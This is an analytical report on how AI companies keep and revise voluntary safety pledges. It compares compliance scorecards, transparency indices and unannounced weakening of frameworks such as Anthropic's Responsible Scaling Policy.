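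Chinese law already required part of what companies pledged in December 2024. The signatories promised to assess the safety of models before making them public. Zhang and colleagues note that rules from August 2023 already made many providers pass a security assessment before release. The pledge also mentions continuous testing and alignment checks, so it adds something to those rules, but a company could keep much of it by following them.

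The Seoul frameworks are harder to explain this way. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and sixteen months later there were twelve. Most of the companies that published had therefore produced a document they didn't have when the pledge began. They may have been describing what they already did, as IBM openly was, but publishing it was new. Meta is also partly a counterexample, because it had a framework with all nine of METR's elements and could have signed only the Code's safety chapter, as xAI did, but it refused the whole Code.

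Existing practice therefore seems to make a company more likely to sign, but does not guarantee it. For a company that already tests its models, the remaining drawbacks of signing are legal and political, and Meta and Google evidently judged these differently in the summer of 2025.

### Different documents under one heading

The figure of twelve frameworks depends on what counts as a framework. Including IBM's summary, Samsung's document and the guidance that Zhipu helped write would raise it to 15 of 20, or 75%. Counting only the companies that have all nine of METR's elements (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would lower it to 6 of 20, or 30%.

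The frameworks differ even in the dangers they cover. Most concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. According to METR, Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are serious harms, but mostly not the ones the Seoul pledge was about. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other differences, including how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause its development.

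Publishing a framework also reveals little about whether a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but bases this on the company's own survey answers. The institute could not tell how much of their frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented.

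Whether a company has signed a pledge can be a poor guide to its safety practices. Mistral signed the Seoul pledge, the EU Code and the Paris Call, but came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). DeepSeek signed none of the three, yet Zhang and colleagues cite a report that it tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't judge how good the tests were.

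## Scoring companies against their promises

To find out whether companies comply, researchers have to examine what they do after signing. Four scorecards attempt this, each giving companies a percentage or a letter grade. The results aren't directly comparable because the scorecards measure three different things: what a company discloses (including evidence that it kept a promise), how much it promised, and how careful it is in general. A careful company can score close to zero on disclosure if it publishes little, and a company that promises almost nothing can keep its word perfectly.

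### The White House commitments, line by line

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most direct test of compliance, because the researchers scored companies against the text they had signed. Each of the 30 indicators is an excerpt from the commitments, scored yes or no. A company got a point if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the excerpt describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. If an indicator concerned a specific model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model.

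Scoring 16 companies took 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately, citing a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time. The scorers got about halfway from that level to perfect agreement, which the researchers call substantial but statisticians usually call moderate. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. Since two careful readers of the same documents disagreed on about one decision in four, accusations that a company has broken these promises are likely to be disputed.

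The companies' commitment to protect model weights included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". For the indicator on this promise, the scorers looked for a document in which the company said it did this. OpenAI and Microsoft had both described a secure research environment with controls on access, so each got the point. Anthropic and Amazon got zero, though either may have limited access all along. Anthropic had described tools for managing access in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but had not specifically written that it restricted access to weights. Amazon had published an account of how it secures weights, but the scorers found nothing in it about which staff could reach them.

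The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and other signs of AI origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by attempted misuse (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
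| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with four points (13.3%), but it signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence. The commitments are weighted differently, with public reporting worth seven points and rewards for reporting flaws worth only two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49%.

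The 92% for watermarking is misleading because the researchers gave half of the companies full marks by default. The commitment covers only audio and visual content, and those companies had no model that produced any. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

The default is worth four points out of 30. Without it, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. The default helps weaker companies more. A company with 11 points, four of them by default, would drop from 37% to 27% without it. The researchers acknowledge that the commitment on model weights made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models, but most of the low scorers on it got no such default. A commitment that didn't apply to a company could therefore raise or lower its score, depending on which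 commitment it was.

The study's published figures conflict. The average score is 52% in the abstract of the published version, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and 53% in the preprint. The preprint also gives two scores for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. These two differ because of Palantir, which has all three points in the chart of scores but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none. Without Palantir's three points, the companies have eight out of a possible 48, or 17%. Only that figure is consistent with eleven companies scoring zero and none scoring above two out of three.

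### Who scored well

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the leading developers, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. On two indicators, the researchers awarded points largely for belonging to the Forum. These indicators cover sharing information with other companies and joining a forum where members share information on risks, and they account for only about 5 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

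The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. This largely repeats the finding about Forum members, because six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. That would support Marchant's view that careful firms are the most eager to sign, at least for the first group the White House approached.

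The individual indicators reveal more than the averages. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. They were also the only two that had tested for every kind of risk the commitments list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

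### What silence means

The main objection to this method is that it counts a lack of disclosure as failure. A company that protected its model weights perfectly but disclosed nothing about it would score zero for that commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, which could help attackers.

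Suppose that in one industry 80% of companies protect their weights and a fifth of those publish evidence of it, while in another only 20% protect their weights but four-fifths of those publish. Both industries score 16%. Yet among the companies that publish nothing, about three-quarters are keeping the promise in the first industry and only about one in twenty in the second. The real score for weight security is 17%, and we can't tell from it which of these industries is closer to the truth.

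The researchers accept this but argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because they made these promises in public and say they favour transparency. They add that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably publish something without helping an attacker. This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but the score still measures disclosure rather than compliance, so it would be wrong to summarise the study as "16 companies kept 53% of their promises".

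A lack of disclosure is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to publicise it. Eight of the 16 companies still got no points on this commitment. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as proof that it had kept the promise, but the scorers didn't award the point because the company hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

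A company that promises to report publicly breaks that promise by not publishing. All the companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations of their flagship models. This is probably the study's best evidence that companies broke a promise, though some of the other eleven have a defence. The commitment applied only to new models above a certain level, which some flagships may not have reached. Companies had also promised to publish safety evaluations only as far as it was responsible to do so.

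The theory of reputation implies that companies will keep the promises outsiders can see and neglect the ones outsiders can't. High scores on reporting and low scores on security are weak evidence for this, because scoring companies from public documents would produce the same pattern even if they kept every promise equally well. Comparing two visible promises is more reliable, and here the companies did much better on the one that helps them sell models.

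Scores can also be too high because the researchers took the documents at face value. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also undermining it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

When companies don't publish what they have done, outsiders can ask them directly. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did this for *MIT Technology Review* on the first anniversary of the commitments. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, six of the first seven signatories answered, and she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. The researchers think her results largely agree with theirs. However, a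 company's answer to a journalist is no easier to verify than its blog posts. The researchers would prefer each company to publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it did about each one. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its promises, so outsiders don't have to search for them, but the company still judges whether the actions are enough.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

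Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They did not check whether the companies follow their frameworks.

They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the passage it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks a score is unfair can therefore point to the passage behind it.

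The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in a young field compared with industries with decades of practice, so they also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 50%, both average 35%, but their peer ceiling is 55%. The ceiling for the twelve real frameworks is 54%, three times the median.

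| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is a useful response to companies that call stronger promises impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. It is probably somewhat too high, though, because scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks up the scorers' most generous mistakes. The ceiling also doesn't show that one company could afford all the best practices at once.

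The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the weakest excuse. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, whereas nobody yet knows exactly how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar one. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit.

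All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tend to mention "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving a number or other condition that an outsider could measure. Several also judge risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. Most scored near zero for promising to look for dangers nobody has listed yet. When they address loss of control over AI, they typically describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will apply.

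With wording like that, even researchers with full access to a company's records could not say whether it had kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own methods than for helping outsiders hold them to account. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments when revising their frameworks.

### General safety practice

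The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than promises. The summer edition has 37 indicators in six areas, including how companies test for dangerous capabilities, how models perform on safety benchmarks, how companies treat whistleblowers, and whether they have a plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Unlike the White House researchers, it used press reports and the results of outside tests. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.AI answered.

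Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only some of the areas and could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The table shows the overall result and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" is the institute's name for preparing to control future systems that could match or exceed people.

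| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.AI | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
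| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Some small differences look larger as letter grades. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02, and is still listed as a C+ in one place in the institute's text. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The broad grouping is more reliable, with three companies near or above 2, Meta well below them, and the other five under 1.

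Unlike the White House researchers and Stelling and colleagues, the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that the whole panel thought the company mediocre or that half rated it highly and half rated it poorly.

The index also combines companies' support for pledges with their actual practices. Companies can earn credit for signing the Seoul commitments or the EU Code of Practice, for reporting to the G7 and for answering the institute's own survey. The index also considers whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company might reject that position and still test its models carefully. Signatures don't decide the grades, since Mistral finished last despite having signed, but including them makes the index harder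 to use as evidence that pledges work.

The panel found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that it was already using a model broadly inside the company before one round of external testing finished. If models are dangerous before release, as companies' own frameworks increasingly assume, that testing came too late to cover part of the risk.

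The panel also compared some policies with conduct. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were not consistent with their policies. They judged Meta most harshly, for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising the company. Reviewers using only company documents would have given credit for the policy and missed the enforcement.

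The survey also brought out information missing from companies' published policies. Meta and Google DeepMind had no published whistleblowing policy, but they gave the institute details or had published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The survey didn't solve the problem of weight security, which the institute left out of the index because companies so rarely disclose it. The White House researchers had scored it and mostly recorded zeros. Leaving it out is fairer to a company that protects its weights in secret, but it also means that a company with terrible security loses no points.

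### Three years of the transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much 13 developers of large general-purpose models disclose, using 100 indicators that cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. News reports such as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this third edition as current in October 2026.

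The index is relevant to self-regulation because it has tracked companies over time and because outsiders can hardly check a promise if companies disclose nothing. It doesn't test any pledge, though, and many of its indicators, such as how much water a company used to train its model, don't correspond to anything in the White House or Seoul commitments.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. It would be easy to read this as a brief improvement followed by a collapse, but the researchers changed their method both times:

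- In 2023 they scored only what companies had already made public.
- In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which gave companies a chance to publish more. Companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and this accounts for much of the rise.
- In 2025 they replaced the set of indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

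Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team made several indicators harder to meet, so a company that changed nothing could have lost points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* gives the same warning about the fall from 58 to 40.

But some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change of indicators can't explain that. The falls were also very uneven. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators alone would probably have lowered their scores by more similar amounts, though Mistral was also among the six companies that did not supply their own report.

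IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. IBM also shows how little the measures have to do with each other. It got 53% on the White House commitments, with zeros for red-teaming, weight security and rewards for reporting flaws, and it still lacked the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. The White House scores are a year older, so IBM may have improved in between. Even so, a company can be very open about how it built a model without having promised much about severe risks.

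The five Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking can bring the worst performers up to the average but may do little more.

None of these scorecards is fully independent of the others. Two of the White House researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index, and they modelled the White House scoring on its first edition. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. Two scorecards may therefore agree about a company because they share researchers, methods or evidence.

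### Why a score is not an effect

Suppose companies that signed a pledge scored 40% beforehand and 60% a year later, while similar companies that didn't sign went from 35% to 50%. The signers gained 20 points, but the others gained 15 without signing, so 15 of the signers' points probably have some other cause, such as pressure from customers or a new law. The best estimate of the pledge's effect is then 5 points, and even that assumes the two groups would have improved equally without it.

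The researchers who studied the White House commitments scored each company only once, after it had signed, so they have no earlier scores to compare against. They also have no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. Such a group would be hard to assemble because nearly all the leading American developers signed. xAI is the obvious exception, but one company with its own peculiarities isn't an adequate comparison group.

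Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that didn't. But the list of first signatories had been public for only about four months when that edition of the index appeared, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Comparing editions doesn't show whether signing pledges changed companies' behavior either. The first edition came out in October 2023, after the first two groups of companies had signed the White House commitments, and changes in method make the later scores hard to compare.

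Better evidence might still be possible for the White House commitments, because companies signed them in three waves. Researchers could use archived copies of company websites to score all 16 companies at several dates, then check whether each wave's scores rose soon after signing while the scores of companies that had not yet signed stayed the same. Apple would be the most useful case because it signed a year after the first group. The scores would still measure disclosure, so a rise might show only that signing makes companies write more.

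In perhaps the clearest change in conduct in these studies, every company that the transparency researchers assessed in both 2023 and 2024 disclosed something new in the second year. No company had promised to do this. They did it within months of getting a poor score, when the researchers asked them specific questions for reports that would be scored and published. Some of the information might have come out anyway, but much of it appeared in those reports.

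## How company policies change between versions

The scorecards compare a company with one version of its promises, but a company can rewrite its own safety framework. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and its next model scores 60. The company can raise the limit to 70 and then release the model without breaking the policy in force. An auditor would have to compare the two versions to see that the company had not kept its original promise.

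A company can change its policy without an outsider's agreement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. California's SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to explain their revisions, but not to get permission.

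### The silent revision rate

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much companies tell readers about these changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that appeared only in the later version.

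Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will publish or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or a blog post, and asked whether someone who read nothing else would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Each material change falls into one of three groups:

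- announced (*A*), if the reader would know both;
- partially announced (*P*), if the company names the commitment or the kind of commitment but not what happened to it;
- silent (*S*), if the company doesn't mention it at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company failed to identify. On the strict reading, a partial announcement counts as silence:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

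On the lenient reading, it doesn't:

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and left out 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 67% (58/86), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 31% (27/86). Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was loosening its commitments, but it didn't list the ones it had loosened.

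The table covers the eight pairs for which the company published an account. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakened | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 56 | 4 | 26 |
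| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Across these pairs, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which made 88 material changes and published no account of any of them. xAI has no silent revision rate, so these changes don't raise the average.

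A redline is a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for each revision since version 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself, the largest revision. Zhu found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries didn't properly identify two of them. Readers still have to work out which of the marked edits matter.

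### Are companies mostly weakening their promises?

Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That figure makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening, which is generous, would lower the share to 48%. Zhu also counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

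Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless the company made its direction clear, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the company didn't mention its subject, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling, since a company that keeps a policy partly for display would rather describe what it has added. The figures don't establish whether any company meant to hide anything.

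These figures are provisional. The study is a preprint by a single author, and nobody else checked the coding by hand. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, so Anthropic's own product was used to assess Anthropic and its competitors. Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputed cases.

When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the company had announced. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to coding decisions, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. If all the changes in one section of a policy count as a single change, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

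SB 53 has required companies to justify changes since 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before that date and 67% for the five completed after it. This difference doesn't show that the law failed or made companies more secretive, because the two groups are tiny and contain different companies. Both the lowest rate (Google DeepMind's 48%) and the highest (Microsoft's 86%) came after the law took effect. The law also requires a justification rather than a list of changes, so there was little reason to expect the rate to fall.

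### What companies changed

One weakened commitment that Stelling and colleagues noticed is Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed it if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, which DeepMind said had "sharpened" its definitions, the company kept only "has been used" and replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". Outsiders now have no number to check, and a model that could speed up research doesn't cross the threshold until somebody uses it that way.

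In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Version 2 keeps only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog. But it did announce a more contentious change, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

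Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and said it was "adjusting" the schedule to align with its regulatory obligations. The EU Code also sets a twelve-month interval, so Microsoft may have weakened its voluntary promise to match a legal minimum.

A count of changes can mislead, because one change to a rule about release can matter more than dozens of new procedures. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones, but it also changed its rule for a model with a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated this change openly, and the new rule is partly an improvement because it requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack.

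Meta had also changed the previous version, 1.1, without giving it a new number. In March 2025 it replaced the file with one that no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most capable ones.

Some revisions strengthen a policy. In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. The changelog properly identified eight of the ten commitments that were strengthened and none of the six that were weakened.

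### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The policy also committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to comply with the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause if adequate protection wasn't ready in time.

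Anthropic first loosened its policy in October 2024, with version 2.0. If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for instance through simpler measures that gave the same assurance. But up to version 2.2, it still promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had the required security.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. The remaining commitments depend on what competitors do and concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

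- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
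- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait when it is in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out a lot, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish an assessment. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "not hard commitments".

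Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the same day. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

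In the policy itself, Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This collective action problem is the race between companies again, and Anthropic's account of the incentives is hard to fault. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen.

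One argument against the change is that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause whatever others do only matters when others don't pause, so dropping it because they might not removes most of its value. The argument about ambiguous tests is also weaker than it looks, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has reason to be more careful. Anthropic says it had previously applied the stricter safeguards in such cases.

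Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fairly good defense against the charge of deception. But the original promise was also less firm than it sounded, and anyone who counted on it in 2023 was relying partly on what competitors would do.

Anthropic rewrote the rules when its models were getting close to one of the policy's thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold required Anthropic to write a detailed argument about the risk of misaligned models, so the timing doesn't prove that the company was escaping an imminent pause.

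In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Amodei, 2026). He also wants legislation to slow the whole industry. Until such a law passes, whether Anthropic stops in a close race depends on its leaders' judgement and no longer on a written trigger.

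### Amendments after version 3.0

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026, not always in the same direction. In version 3.1 it clarified that the threshold for AI research means a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Doubled productivity would probably have been easier to reach, since researchers can get twice as much done without progress becoming twice as fast. Anthropic also stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It said that neither edit significantly changed the substance. Zhu counted four commitments weakened and one added in the whole revision.

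In version 3.2, Anthropic strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. This partly addresses the common complaint that companies pick their own auditors for voluntary audits. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, and revised its threshold for AI research again in version 3.4.

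Anthropic could still meet the research threshold after these revisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the research threshold. The company based this conclusion on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A threshold that depends on a forecast gives an earlier warning, but outsiders can hardly verify when a company has crossed it.

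### Telling learning from retreat

A weakened commitment may reflect the kind of learning that Karnofsky defends, and the company's stated reason is one clue to whether it does. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. The company later admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that the short deadline had led to rushed tests. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the breach voluntarily, but the change also relaxed a deadline the company had missed. Publishing results from rushed and unrushed tests side by side would have provided better evidence than the explanation alone.

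Rivals or politics may give a company good reasons to change its policy, but those reasons contain no new information about whether the original safeguard was needed. Most of Anthropic's argument for dropping the unconditional pause rested on such reasons. Anthropic did learn something about method from its difficulty in interpreting test results, but that lesson supports better tests or a wider safety margin more than a weaker promise.

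Timing is another clue. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic amended its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only the most advanced insiders working under state pressure. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The narrower standard might have been more realistic, but a company that wanted to be believed would have made the change earlier or met the old standard first.

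When a company replaces one commitment with another, it matters whether the new one serves the same purpose. Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviews give the public much more information than its earlier policy required. That disclosure might embarrass the company into being more cautious, but it doesn't prevent it from releasing a model.

Readers can only apply these tests if they can see the changes. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy, in a form that readers can check against the text. The EU's AI Office already receives each new version from the Code's signatories, so it could draw up such lists itself. A list wouldn't stop companies from weakening their policies, and they might comply by listing every trivial edit and leaving readers to find the important ones. But it would make it harder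 for a company to remove a number and claim that it had only sharpened a definition.

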